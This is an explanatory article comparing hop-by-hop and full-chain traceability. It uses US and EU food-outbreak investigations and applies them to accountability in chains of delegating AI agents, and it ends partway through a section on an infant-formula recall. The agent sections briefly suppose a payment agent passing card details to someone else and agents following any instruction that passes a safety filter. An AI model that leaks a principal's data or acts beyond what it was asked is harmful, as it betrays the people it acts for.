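# Accountability in chains of AI agents: must it see every hop or only the adjacent ones?

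## What is the difference between tracing every hop and tracing only the adjacent ones?

Traceability is the ability to find out where a thing came from, what happened to it on the way and where it went. When a product harms someone, food and drug regulators depend on traceability to find the source and everyone else who received the same product. AI systems now hand parts of their work to other AI systems, which creates a similar need. When a chain of these systems books the wrong flight or pays the wrong account, someone must be able to find out who did what and who is responsible.

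A hop is one handover from one party in a chain to the next. In adjacent-hop tracing, which the food trade calls "one up, one down", each party records only its direct supplier and direct customer. A full-chain record shows the whole path in one place. Many working systems fall between the two.

### Lettuce and a plane ticket

A lettuce might travel four hops, from a farm to a packer, then to a processor that cuts it up for bagged salad, then to a distributor and finally to a shop. Under adjacent-hop tracing, the processor can name the packer and the distributor, and the shop can name only the distributor. GS1 (2017), the non-profit body behind the common barcode standards, points out in its *Global Traceability Standard* that a firm often does not know who supplies its suppliers, and that those relationships may be commercially sensitive. The chain also forms as firms buy and sell, without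 anyone planning it in advance.

Firms usually track lettuce by the lot rather than by the head. A lot is a batch that a firm identifies as one group and recalls together if contamination is known or suspected. Lots have no standard size, according to *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (Golan, Krissoff and colleagues, 2004), a study by economists at the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. A lot may be a truckload, a day's production or one cow.

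Food lots also change along the way. An apple packer in the same study keeps each grower's fruit apart on arrival, because it pays growers by the size and grade of their apples, but may then ship several growers' apples in one truckload. Combining them is a transformation, a step that mixes, cuts, repacks or rewrites what came in to produce a new item. The US traceability rule for high-risk foods, *Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (eCFR, 2022), counts commingling, repacking and relabelling as transformation and requires a new lot code for the result. A firm that only ships the food must keep the old code.

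Tracing the bagged salad back to the farms therefore depends on the processor's record of which incoming lots went into which outgoing lot. Without it, even perfect records at the farm and the shop can't connect the two. Golan and colleagues observe that some firms find it efficient to link incoming and outgoing lots and others may not.

Investigators use traceback to follow records from the harmed person towards the source, and trace-forward to follow them from the source towards everyone who received the item. AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025), a handbook for US outbreak teams, adds the idea of convergence, the point where several traceback legs meet. A simplified case in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) shows why a single leg seldom identifies the source. Customers fall ill after eating at two restaurants and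 shopping at one grocery store, which have 15 suppliers in their supply chains. One restaurant's records lead to two distributors. One distributor bought directly from a grower, while the other bought from a repacker, who bought from a packer, who bought from a different grower. Investigators find the one grower common to all three outlets only after tracing the other two outlets' supplies as well.

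Investigating one tuna outbreak required tracing shipments both backward and forward. Food Safety News' *Traceback Investigations* (2014) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced shipments back from four restaurants through 45 suppliers before it found the source. Analysts then traced shipments forward from that supplier to 20 more restaurants where customers had reported falling ill. A recall of 58,000 pounds of frozen tuna followed.

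An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, including calling software tools and other agents. For example, a traveller asks an assistant, A, for a refundable flight to Lisbon under 300 euros. A delegates the search and the reservation to a booking agent, B, and B delegates the charge to a payment agent, C. The traveller is the principal, the person the whole chain acts for. At each hop, a delegator hands a task to a delegatee.

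Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as work, and therefore brings in accountability for the outcome. An accountable party can be identified, has to explain what it did and bears the consequences. With software agents, accountability leads back to people and companies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) accordingly separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A, B and C may each have a different owner, so finding the person who answers for a bad booking may mean going from one company to another twice.

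Instructions also change along the chain. A turns the traveller's sentence into a search request, and B turns the search result into an order to charge a card. Suppose A leaves the word "refundable" out of its request. B finds a cheap ticket, C charges the right amount, and both have done what their delegators asked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches of intent like this can spread quickly down a chain if each agent carries out any instruction that does not trip a safety filter. To find where the word was lost, someone has to compare A's input with its output.

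Traceback here starts with the traveller and goes through A and B to C. If C turned out to charge cards twice, trace-forward would be needed to find every other traveller whose payment passed through C. Under adjacent-hop tracing, C can name only the agents that hired it.

### A number is not a path

Serialization means giving every package its own number. WHO's *Policy paper on traceability of medical products* (2021) treats serialization and full-chain tracing as separate features, and a system can have either without the other. They are easy to confuse because they often appear together in drug regulation.

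A manufacturer enters the unique number of a box of tablets in a database, and months later a pharmacist scans the box to confirm that the number is valid. The box may have passed through two wholesalers or six in between, and neither record shows how many. WHO calls this a "book-end approach" and gives the European Union's medicines system as an example. By contrast, suppose 400 cases of lettuce with the same lot code travel from one packer through one distributor to one shop, and each firm notes the code on arrival and departure. The records then show the complete path, even though no case has its own number. In WHO's judgement, lot records of this kind may be enough for a recall, though they cannot detect a fake that enters the supply chain.

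Serial numbers do make the record more precise, but they don't extend it further back. If the distributor sends 300 of those cases to one shop and 100 to another, the lot records identify both shops, but they give only three-to-one odds that a particular case went to the first. GS1 says that without individual numbers, the path of a single object can only be known as a probability.

The same holds for agents. A could attach a one-time code to the traveller's request, and C could check the code before charging the card. C would then know that the request was genuine, but the code would not show that B had handled the request.

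### Four questions and five designs

"Seeing" a hop involves several separate questions: whether anyone records the handover, who holds the record, who can read it without having to ask, and how quickly someone can assemble the separate hops into a path.

If every firm in the lettuce chain keeps flawless adjacent records, those records together cover every hop, and a full-chain record might contain no additional facts. The two systems differ in where the facts are kept, who may read them and how long it takes to combine them. GS1 distinguishes five ways of sharing traceability data along these lines. The table adds the two-ends check from WHO's paper and regroups them all into the five designs that matter for food, drugs and agents.

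| Design | Which hops are on record? | Who holds the records? | Who can read the whole path by default? | How fast is assembly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent records only | All, one by one | Each party holds its own | Nobody | One inquiry per hop, in sequence |
| Travelling history | All, in a file that grows at each hop | Each party holds the file as it stood at that point | The last party | Immediate for the last party |
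| Central registry | All that the parties report | The registry's operator | The operator, and anyone it admits | One query |
| Check at the two ends only | None in between | A database of valid numbers | Nobody | The check cannot supply a path |
| On-request assembly | All, one by one | Each party holds its own | Nobody, until an investigator asks | Depends on the deadline for answering |

Adjacent records are the natural starting point because they require little extra work. Golan and colleagues note that most US firms already keep their receipts and bills, so one-up, one-down tracing of a standard set of facts would hardly change their bookkeeping.

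A travelling history, which GS1 calls the cumulative model, gives the shop a record of everything that happened upstream, but the farm still sees no further than the packer. GS1 also expects difficulties for receiving firms, which would have to process large volumes of data and perhaps check nested digital signatures. In the plane ticket example, if the history moves forward with the task, it is complete when it reaches C, the agent furthest from the traveller. The traveller has the most reason to read it, but sees nothing beyond A unless the history comes back with the ticket.

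A party that contributes data to a central registry may not be able to read what the registry holds. GS1 describes registries, such as those a regulator runs, that accept data from every party but let only their owner query it. A farm could report every sale to such a registry and never learn where its lettuce ended up. In blockchain systems, every participant keeps a copy of the same ledger but may be unable to read all of it, because other participants may have encrypted the sensitive entries or stored only a digital fingerprint of them.

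On-request assembly uses the same records as the adjacent design and adds a duty to produce them quickly. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US food rule, which the FDA may not enforce before July 2028, gives firms 24 hours to send the agency a sortable spreadsheet. But the deadline applies to each firm separately, and investigators cannot send a request to a firm they have not yet identified. If each firm's records name only its neighbours, and every firm takes the full 24 hours, the lettuce investigator needs four days to learn the farm's name, starting from the shop.

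GS1's "networked" model is meant to shorten the process by letting firms query partners beyond their immediate neighbours, while each firm still keeps its own data. This raises what GS1 calls the data discovery problem. The shop must find out that the farm belongs to its chain, and the farm needs a reason to trust a query from a company it has never dealt with. In 2017 GS1 was still developing standards for this and did not consider them ready for the market.

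### Breadth, depth and precision

No system records everything. Golan and colleagues imagine a shopper who scans a packet of beef and learns the animal's birthplace, lineage, vaccinations and pasture. The shopper would still know nothing about pest control in the barn. They therefore describe traceability systems along three dimensions:

- Breadth is the amount of information that the system records.
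- Depth is how far back or forward the system tracks.
- Precision is how surely the system can pinpoint a particular product's movement or characteristics, which depends on the size of the tracking unit and the error rate that its users accept.

How far back records must go depends on their purpose. Records for coffee need to go back only to processing to support the claim that it is decaffeinated, but to the bean or seed to support the claim that it is not genetically engineered. Costs rise along all three dimensions. Tracking five tons of produce takes less paperwork in five one-ton lots than in 1,000 ten-pound lots. A chicken pot pie, whose ingredients come from lots that are mixtures of other lots, is far harder to trace than a lettuce that a grower sells directly to a shop.

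In the plane ticket example, breadth is whether A's log contains only the instruction to B or also the tools and models involved. Precision is whether the log has an entry for each action or one for the whole session. Depth is whether the record stops at B or reaches C. Adjacent-hop tracing and a full-chain record differ in depth. More breadth or precision can't make up for missing depth, because A could store every word it exchanged with B and still have no record that C exists.

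Tracing more hops is not always worthwhile. Golan and colleagues argue that records for controlling germs in food may need to go back only to the last "kill step", a treatment such as cooking or irradiation that destroys them. In a chain of agents, the closest equivalent would be a reliable check of the work on delivery. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such checks are practical for some tasks, like mathematical proofs, and difficult or expensive for others, like open-ended research. A can compare B's reservation with the traveller's request and catch a non-refundable fare without knowing about the hops beyond B. But a correct receipt from C does not show whether C passed the card details to someone else.

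## How well does hop-by-hop tracing find the source of a food outbreak?

Investigators who trace a suspect food hop by hop can usually name the firms that may have handled it, but they can seldom tell which lot made someone ill. They also need to know which food to trace, and in two of the largest outbreaks since 2002, more time passed before they identified the food than after.

### What each firm has to record

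The US Bioterrorism Act of 2002 made adjacent-hop tracing a legal duty. Under the FDA's rules, a firm must record the name, address and telephone number of whoever supplied a food, whoever received it and whoever transported it, along with the date, the quantity and a description. *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, describes two limits. Only manufacturers, processors and packers had to record a lot number, and only if one existed. The FDA could demand the records within 24 hours, but only once it reasonably believed that a food was contaminated and seriously dangerous. It therefore had no power to check before an emergency whether firms were keeping them.

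The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act exempts farms and restaurants, the two ends of the chain. Exempting farms does little harm to a traceback, because the packer still has to record which farm it bought from. Exempting restaurants matters more, because if a restaurant has kept no invoices, the investigator doesn't know which distributor has the record of the sale.

The EU adopted a similar duty in the same year. Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002 took effect in 2005 and requires food businesses to be able to identify their direct suppliers and the businesses they supply. It covers farms and restaurants, though they don't have to record sales to consumers. Firms must give the information to the authorities on demand, but the article sets no deadline in hours. It also doesn't require firms to record which incoming lots went into which outgoing ones.

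### From the patients to a farm

The FDA's *Report to Congress On Enhancing Tracking and Tracing of Food and Recordkeeping*, which the agency submitted in 2016, divides a traceback into five steps:

1. Identify the food that the patients have in common.
2. Choose the shops and restaurants from which to start. The FDA prefers at least three, in different parts of the country, where several patients ate or shopped and where receipts or shopper cards fix the date.
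3. Work out which shipments could have been on the shelf or in the kitchen on those dates.
4. Follow each of those shipments back, firm by firm.
5. Find the point where the legs converge.

The Congressional Research Service's report takes its simulated investigation, with three outlets and 15 suppliers, from this FDA document. Investigators trace the food back from Restaurant A, Grocery Store B and Restaurant C at the same time. The grocery store's supply chain is the shortest, with one distributor that bought from one firm, Grower and Packer C. Investigators find that firm with two inquiries, but this is weak evidence that it was the source, since the distributor or the store could have contaminated the food instead. Restaurant C's chain leads back to two growers and Restaurant A's to three, so investigators can single out Grower and Packer C only by comparing all three chains.

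Steps 3 and 4 are harder than the diagram suggests. Patients have usually thrown the packaging away, so investigators estimate the likely shipments from delivery dates, stock rotation and how fast the product sells. Then they have to match the same shipment across two firms' records. In a 2012 salmonella outbreak, the FDA found that one supplier called a product "tuna ground meat AAA" and the next firm called it "frozen yellow fin tuna CO treated". Both firms had recorded the handover, but the descriptions gave investigators little reason to connect the two records.

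### Forty groceries and five complete paths

To test the system, the inspector general's staff bought ten kinds of food in each of four metropolitan areas, 40 products in all, and asked each shop where its product had come from. They then asked each supplier the same question, working back along the chain until they reached a farm, the US border or a firm that named no source.

Investigators traced five of 40 products through every stage: three cartons of eggs, a yogurt and a bottle of water. The eggs had gone directly from a farm to a shop. For 31 products, the investigators could identify only the firms that had probably handled them, and for the other four they could not identify even the probable firms.

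Most of the 31 partial results came from firms that were obeying the law. None of the 21 retailers interviewed kept lot numbers, and neither did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms, because the rules did not require them to. These firms could only give a range of deliveries that might have included the product. Mixing food from different farms widened the range further. Of 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 combined produce from more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 combined produce from 100 or more. When asked about a single bag of flour, one storage firm listed every farm that had supplied wheat in the previous harvest season.

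The HHS Office of Inspector General also reported that 59 percent of the firms failed to supply all the required contact details. This overstates how poor the records were for tracing, because a missing telephone number counted as a failure. Only six of 118 firms named no source. More firms gave incomplete details of their recipients (52 percent) than of their sources (20 percent). Most firms had one source for the product and several customers, and some managers remembered the source without checking their records.

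The same test supports opposite opinions of adjacent records. Investigators could name the probable handlers of 36 of the 40 products, but could follow the actual product in only five cases. Industry comments to the FDA mostly held that the existing duty was sufficient, while the agency considered it full of gaps. They may have disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. The FDA observed that many comments dealt with recalls, in which a firm starts with a known lot number and looks up who bought that lot. A traceback often starts without a lot number.

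### Rehearsals with willing firms

*Pilot Projects for Improving Product Tracing along the Food Supply System* (McEntire and Bhatt, 2012) describes 14 mock traces that the Institute of Food Technologists, a US scientific society, ran for the FDA. The participating firms used their real records for tomatoes, peanut butter and packaged Kung Pao meals. They had volunteered and knew a request was coming, so they probably responded faster than an ordinary firm would.

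In one tomato trace, the waits for four replies added up to 79 and a half hours, and investigators took a little over two and a half hours to read and understand them. The retailer took 23 hours and 55 minutes to reply, its distributor 29 hours and 10 minutes, the repacker just under five hours and a grower about 21 and a half hours. Elsewhere in the pilots, one distributor replied within 25 minutes and one retail chain took more than eight days.

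Some traces stopped when a firm declined to take part. Another trace led to firms outside the project because the retailer had changed its tomato supplier. Even complete responses took work to combine. Most arrived as PDF files, and the technology companies testing tracing software spent three to seven days loading the data, which the software could then search in seconds. Some participants had never considered how an investigator would combine their records with their suppliers'.

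In the peanut butter traces, the manufacturer wrote lot numbers by hand on its shipping documents, but none of the distributors recorded them or tracked the jars by lot on the way to the shop. Across the pilots, McEntire and Bhatt found that records were less detailed the closer they were to the consumer, where tracebacks begin.

Their report also contains good evidence for adjacent records. The researchers built a computer model with four manufacturers, two distribution centres and two retailers, and compared two ways of tracing. In one, every firm recorded the manufacturer's lot numbers. In the other, distributors and retailers recorded only purchase orders, which identify a shipment between two neighbours. After seven simulated days, purchase orders narrowed the search almost as far as lot numbers did, to 108 lots rather than 103, but produced about twice as many entries to sort through,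 310 rather than 148.

In the model, each distributor strictly links incoming orders to outgoing ones. Many real distributors only assume that the oldest stock left first. Adjacent records can therefore be almost as precise as lot tracking, provided that firms also keep good internal records.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose each firm's record has a chance *p* of being usable, independent of the other firms' records. A path that needs *n* records is then complete with chance *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.95, that chance is 0.86 for three hops, 0.74 for six and 0.54 for twelve.

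The value 0.95 is realistic for the easiest task, naming any supplier. In the inspector general's test, 112 of 118 firms (0.949) named one. But three other retailers never replied, and the inspectors replaced them with different shops. Counting those three as failures lowers *p* to 0.93 and the six-hop figure to 0.63.

When a chain branches, *n* is the total number of records investigators need across the branches they check. Checking only Restaurant C's longest branch requires answers from four firms, which gives 0.81. Checking both of its branches requires answers from five, which gives 0.77.

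The chance of tracing an exact lot differs so much between kinds of firm that a single *p* is misleading. In the 2009 test, 85 percent of the products carried lot information on the package, 32 percent of distributors and similar firms kept it, and 89 percent of the processors and packers interviewed did. Of the facilities that bought from farms, 59 percent mixed produce from no more than ten farms. Multiplying these four rates gives about 0.14, or six products in 40, close to the five that the inspectors traced. The match is partly luck, since the eggs never passed through a distributor, but the calculation shows that distributors and similar firms lowered the chance most. If they had all kept lot information, the result would be 0.45.

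When each firm's answer names the next firm to ask, as in the lettuce chain, the waiting times add up. If investigators already know the whole path, they can ask every firm at once and wait only for the slowest. That would have shortened the tomato trace above from 79 and a half hours to about 29. One restaurant chain in the pilots knew its supply chain so well that it identified the grower and the fields in just over 24 hours. The Institute of Food Technologists later reported that, in pilots with leafy greens, investigations went better when firms supplied extended product information during the traceback.

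Real waits are much less regular than the formula suggests. McEntire and Bhatt examined the FDA's records from a 2008 salmonella outbreak in cantaloupe. One leg with five firms took 14 days, while another with three firms took 16. A third leg, with four firms, took only five days, perhaps because FDA headquarters telephoned a distributor that had already answered two similar requests. Elsewhere the investigators lost time to a weekend, an absent manager, a receipt that said only "produce" and a local FDA office that took five days to pass on its documents. In this small sample of four legs, the number of hops predicted little about the delay, and a single slow answer could add more time than an extra hop.

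### The second copy

The formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup> doesn't account for a safeguard in adjacent-hop tracing. Both the seller and the buyer record each handover, so the information can survive the loss of one copy. If each copy has an independent 0.05 chance of being missing, the chance that both are missing is 0.0025. The chance of having at least one copy for every hop of a six-hop path is then 0.985, rather than 0.74 with only one copy per hop.

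A traceback seldom gets the full benefit of records kept by both buyer and seller, because it reaches the buyer first. When a shop can't say who supplied its tomatoes, the supplier's invoice still exists, but the investigator doesn't know which supplier to visit. The investigator needs another clue, such as a brand name on a carton or another branch of the investigation that passes through the same distributor. Otherwise officials have to ask every plausible seller in the region.

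The second copy also covers only the handover, so if a repacker loses its record of which tomatoes went into which boxes, no supplier or customer has a duplicate.

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent, and the inspector general's results allow a rough test of that. Six firms gave no information about their sources, and the same six gave none about their recipients. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one firm in the sample to fail at both. One of the six, an ice manufacturer, had gone out of business, so both sets of its records were gone. Missing records therefore tend to come from firms that provide no records at all, but their neighbours in the chain may still have their own records of the same handovers.

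Failures may also cluster by product. Three of the six silent firms had handled the same bottle of juice. If six failures fell at random on 40 similar chains, three or more would land on the same chain only about once in 85 tries. This is only weak evidence of clustering, because a juice with many suppliers has more firms that can fail. Where failures do cluster, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> underestimates the chance that a typical path is unbroken, because several failures fall on a path that one alone would have broken.

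The test could not show whether neighbouring firms tend to fail together, which matters most for the second copy. The inspectors stopped following a branch as soon as a firm failed to name a source, so they never learned whether that firm's supplier would also have failed to name one.

### Where the weeks go

According to the Congressional Research Service's April 2026 report, the FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, with at least 2,592 illnesses, 357 hospitalisations and 27 deaths. In at least ten of these investigations, covering at least 300 patients, nobody has identified the contaminated food.

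An investigation that never names a food has usually stalled at the first step, because patients can't remember what they ate or they name too many foods in common. Even a perfect record of every hop can't help until investigators know which product to look up, so it would be wrong to count those ten as failures of tracing. Some of the ten may still involve poor records, because officials sometimes trace several suspect foods to see which one leads to a common source. The published total doesn't separate these cases. It also leaves out the clearest tracing failures, in which investigators know the food but never find where the contamination began.

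The 2008 outbreak of *Salmonella* Saintpaul shows how the two problems can be hard to separate. The first known patients fell ill in mid-April. New Mexico's health department alerted the national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 22 May, about five weeks later. Interviews pointed to tomatoes, and in early June the FDA warned consumers against several raw varieties. Investigators traced tomatoes for weeks without finding a common source. Officials did not warn vulnerable people against raw jalapeño peppers until 9 July. On 21 July the FDA announced that it had found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño at a Texas distributor, and on 30 July it reported the strain on a farm in Mexico.

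It took roughly 15 weeks to get from the first illness to the farm. About five passed before the alert and another seven before the warning about peppers. Tracing the peppers took the remaining three. The outbreak eventually reached more than 1,400 confirmed cases, and the tomato industry estimated its lost sales at $100 million or more, as McEntire and Bhatt report.

In hindsight, the tomato traces were right not to point to a common contaminated source, because there was none. But with poor records, investigators could not easily tell whether there was no common source or they had failed to find it. Better tracing might have ruled out tomatoes sooner, but it would not have helped people remember the salsa they had eaten.

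An outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* began in Germany in early May 2011. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, learned of a cluster of severely ill children in Hamburg on 19 May. A week later, Hamburg's authorities wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers. Few patients remembered eating sprouts, which often came as a garnish. Investigators therefore asked one restaurant's kitchen what went into each dish and compared what sick and healthy diners had ordered. Meanwhile, delivery records linked 41 clusters of illness to a single sprout farm in Lower Saxony. On 10 June the federal authorities named sprouts as the cause.

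Investigators still could not tell from the German trace alone whether the farm or its seeds had introduced the bacteria. On 24 June France reported a cluster near Bordeaux, where patients had eaten sprouts that had no connection with the German farm. The French and German seed records both led back to one lot of fenugreek seeds from Egypt, which the European Food Safety Authority named on 5 July as the most likely common link. Investigators had named sprouts nearly six weeks after the first illnesses. Finding the seed lot took another 25 days, but only 11 days after the French cluster gave them a second trace to compare.

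The source of a US listeria outbreak in ready-made pasta meals was a supplier to the company that issued the first recall. The first known patients fell ill in the summer of 2024. In June 2025 the meal maker FreshRealm recalled its chicken fettuccine alfredo after genetic sequencing matched the patients' strain to a sample of the product. The bacteria could have come from the chicken, the sauce or the pasta. In September, tests found the same strain in linguine from another FreshRealm meal, and investigators identified the pasta's supplier, Nate's Fine Foods.

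Moving up that one hop took about three months. FreshRealm presumably knew all along who made its pasta, but it had no reason to single out that supplier until the laboratory result. Sequencing can sometimes replace tracing through records. According to the FDA, when a patient's strain matches one that inspectors have already sampled in a food or a factory, investigators can go straight to that source. Identifying the supplier in the pasta outbreak also made it possible to trace the pasta forward. Nate's had sold pasta to other food companies, and recalls of pasta salads and ready meals at several supermarket chains followed.

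## Does a lot code that travels with the food speed up the trace?

A lot code that stays with a food can shorten a traceback by letting investigators go straight to the firm that last packed or processed the food. The US Food Traceability Rule of 2022 uses lot codes this way. Each firm still exchanges records only with its direct supplier and customer, so no firm has to hold the whole path. Enforcement has not begun, so the rule is still untested in an outbreak.

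### What travels with the lettuce

The rule requires firms to make a record at seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling before packing, initial packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing boat, shipping, receiving and transformation. At each event, the firm must record "key data elements", such as dates, locations, supplier details and the traceability lot code.

Firms assign the first lot code to produce when they pack it, and to fish when they first receive it on land. According to FDA's web page *Traceability Lot Code*, the code then stays the same until somebody transforms the food. If the supplier is exempt from the rule, the firm that receives the food must assign a code, unless that firm is a shop or restaurant. The code travels with the name, telephone number and address of the place that assigned it. Firms can send the code and these details on an invoice,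 in a shipment notice or by email, and they don't have to print the code on the package.

The table follows the bagged lettuce from farm to shop, with invented codes.

| Firm | Tracking event | Lot code afterwards | Source of that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Harvesting | None yet | None yet |
| Packer | Initial packing | P-17 | Packer |
| Processor | Transformation | S-52 | Processor |
| Distributor | Receiving and shipping | S-52 | Processor |
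| Shop | Receiving | S-52 | Processor |

An investigator who starts at the shop finds code S-52 and the processor's address in the shop's records, so they can skip the distributor. The processor must have recorded which incoming lots went into S-52, so its records lead to P-17 and the packer. The packer's records name the farm. If every firm takes the full 24 hours to reply, the investigator learns the farm's name in three days rather than four.

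The saving grows with the number of firms that only pass the food on. With three distributors in a row, tracing through adjacent records would take six inquiries, while tracing by lot code would still take three. But every transformation adds an inquiry, because the new code points only to the firm that assigned it.

The tomato trace that took 79 and a half hours in the 2012 pilots gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. Under the rule, the repacker would have assigned a new code, and the retailer's records would have pointed directly to the repacker. Skipping the distributor, which took 29 hours, would have cut the total by a little over a third, to about 50 hours, if the others had replied at the same speed.

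The shop can hold this pointer without learning who the processor is. A distributor might not want its customers to know its suppliers, since the customers could then buy from them directly. The rule therefore allows a "source reference" in place of the address. This can be the source's FDA registration number or a link to a web page that opens only for people with a government email address. The FDA must be able to read the page without charge or delay.

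Of the five designs, the rule uses on-request assembly, with one pointer added. It isn't a travelling history, because the processor replaces the packer's code with its own. The ordinary adjacent records remain as a fallback, so if the shop has lost the code but knows its supplier, the investigator can still go to the distributor.

The shortcut works only towards the source. In a trace-forward, the processor can name the distributor but not the shops, so investigators still have to ask the distributor who received S-52. But once a recall notice lists the code, every shop that recorded it can check its own stock without waiting for the investigators.

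The sortable spreadsheet that firms must send within 24 hours should remove some of the data-loading work that slowed the 2012 pilots. But its accuracy depends on the information that firms receive from each other. When the FDA (2025) proposed delaying the rule, it said that even the few well-prepared firms were having difficulty because they relied on accurate data from partners who might not be ready.

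### Which foods and firms the rule leaves out

The rule covers only foods on the FDA's Food Traceability List, which includes leafy greens, cucumbers, melons, soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters and many kinds of fish. Walnuts are not on the list, although the Congressional Research Service names them among the sources of recent *E. coli* outbreaks. The FDA plans to revise the list about every five years, and an addition takes effect two years after the final notice, so a food may stay outside the rule for years after its first large outbreak.

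The rule exempts many small firms, including produce farms with average sales of up to $25,000 a year, egg farms with fewer than 3,000 hens, and shops and restaurants that sell up to $250,000 worth of food a year. The FDA estimates that 63 percent of produce farms are exempt, with about 1 percent of covered produce sales, as are 19 percent of retail food establishments, also with about 1 percent of sales. The agency concludes that the exemptions will not limit its ability to trace food. Its figures support that for most of the food supply, but they don't show how often outbreaks begin on small farms.

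Other exemptions depend on what happens to the food. Firms that mix certain raw commodities from different farms need only one-up, one-down records, but this exemption does not cover most fresh fruit and vegetables. Food that is treated to reduce germs can leave the system if the firm documents the treatment. This follows the argument for tracing only as far back as the last kill step. It reduces record-keeping where contamination is least likely to survive, but if the treatment fails, investigators have no lot code to follow beyond that point.

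The rule also lets firms decide how large a lot is. The FDA points out that smaller lots might mean smaller recalls, but Congress has prohibited the agency from requiring firms to track individual cases.

Some firms want shops, restaurants and warehouses exempted from recording lot codes. Food Safety Magazine, a trade publication, reports that several comments on the draft rule called the code unnecessary because purchase orders and shipping documents already link products to their suppliers. The computer model from the 2012 pilots partly supports this argument, since purchase orders narrowed the search almost as far as lot numbers did. A House committee has directed the FDA to run four pilot projects on tracebacks in which shops, restaurants and warehouses do not record the codes.

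Most tracebacks begin at the shop, so an exemption of this kind would remove the lot code where investigators start. They would have to go through the distributor, and possibly a warehouse, before reaching a firm that had recorded one. Even with codes, investigators still have to estimate which lots were on the shelf when a patient went shopping.

Congress also told the FDA to build its own system to receive and organise tracing data. The agency began work on it in 2022 and in March 2025 expected to finish by January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office found in January 2026 that the system still did not exist, and the FDA then expected to complete it by July 2028. It remained unfinished in April 2026. Without it, investigators may receive tidy spreadsheets from every firm within a day and still have to combine them by other means.

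The FDA expects the rule to speed up investigations. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) also lists less wasted food and fewer unnecessary precautions by consumers as benefits. These forecasts depend on most firms keeping accurate codes.

### Mangoes in 2.2 seconds

The best-known evidence for fast tracing comes from a trial by Walmart and IBM, announced in October 2016. Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's head of food safety, bought a packet of sliced mangoes at a Walmart store and asked his staff to find the farm they came from as fast as possible. According to LF Decentralized Trust, the organisation behind the blockchain software that IBM used, the staff began calling and emailing distributors and suppliers. In Agri-Pulse's *FDA's Yiannas on the road toward a new era in food safety*, an interview from his later time at the FDA, Yiannas recalled that the search took six days, 18 hours and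 26 minutes.

Walmart and IBM then built a shared blockchain record of the mangoes' supply chain. Walmart traced the same mangoes in 2.2 seconds at a live demonstration for the media, according to Babson Thought & Action, a business school's magazine.

That is about 266,000 times faster, but the two figures measure different work. The first covers finding each firm, waiting for its reply and making sense of its records. The second covers only a search through records that growers, distributors, processors, warehouses and shops had already supplied. *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (Kamath, 2018) lists the facts every participant had to enter, including the lot number, pack date, quantity, purchase order number and shipment identifiers. The 2.2 seconds don't include the time spent collecting and entering them.

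Kamath's case study takes its timings from Walmart, and its funder was a research institute with IBM as a paying member, so it isn't an independent test. The short search time is still believable, because the software in the 2012 pilots was similarly fast once it had the data. The search was fast because the records were already in one place. An ordinary shared database could have been just as fast, though a blockchain makes it harder for a participant to alter old entries.

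The trial was also much easier than an outbreak investigation. Yiannas knew which food to trace and had the packet in front of him. He had one path to follow, and the firms along it had agreed to take part. Outbreak investigators seldom have the packet, they must compare several paths, and some suppliers may never have joined the system.

The manual benchmark has weaknesses too. FoodNavigator-Asia's *From 7 days to 2 seconds* (2018) calls Walmart's trace a hypothetical exercise, so the suppliers had less reason to hurry than they would if people were falling ill. Seven days is also a single measurement of one packet, and waits in the 2012 pilots varied widely.

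### Why the mango system grew slowly

Walmart announced in September 2018 that its suppliers of leafy greens must use blockchain within a year to trace their products back to the farm (Smith, 2018). Four years later it had added only one more item, which Global Trade Magazine identifies as green bell peppers. Tracing the produce on the platform still took seconds, but PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that many small and medium-sized suppliers struggled to join.

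Despite that headline, the project was still running, though Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a writer on technology and business, described it as moving more slowly than planned. He attributed the slow progress of such projects mainly to the difficulty of getting many organisations to work together. The participants are often competitors, have different priorities and don't trust each other. TradeLens, a shipping platform that IBM ran with the shipping company Maersk, had signed up 15 major ocean carriers and more than 270 port terminals, but the partners announced its closure in November 2022 because it had not become commercially viable.

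IBM later combined its food-tracing network, Food Trust, with its Supply Chain Intelligence Suite to help firms comply with the FDA rule, according to Food Safety Magazine's *IBM and iFoodDS Announce Joint Solution for Compliance with FDA's Food Traceability*. IBM stopped selling the suite in May 2025, but existing customers may still have the service, so this alone doesn't show that Food Trust has closed.

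Walmart's requirements follow the FDA's design instead. In its supplier guide, *Food Traceability*, Walmart asks suppliers to send lot codes, and the source of each code, in an electronic notice with every shipment. The guide doesn't mention blockchain. A supplier can comply by sending data to its direct customer, without joining a ledger that its competitors also use. Walmart applies the requirement to all food. When the FDA postponed the federal rule, Walmart kept its own starting date of August 2025 for foods on the agency's list. It can reject deliveries or charge penalties if the information is missing. The company also says it is working on ways to track products from end to end.

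### A recall that left the product on sale

Three months after that starting date, shops across the United States failed to remove a product whose source was known. On 8 November 2025, ByHeart recalled some lots of its infant formula because of an outbreak of infant botulism, a form of poisoning that can stop a baby's breathing. Three days later it extended the recall to all its formula. By 10 December, officials had counted 51 suspected or confirmed cases in 19 states, all in babies who had consumed ByHeart formula.

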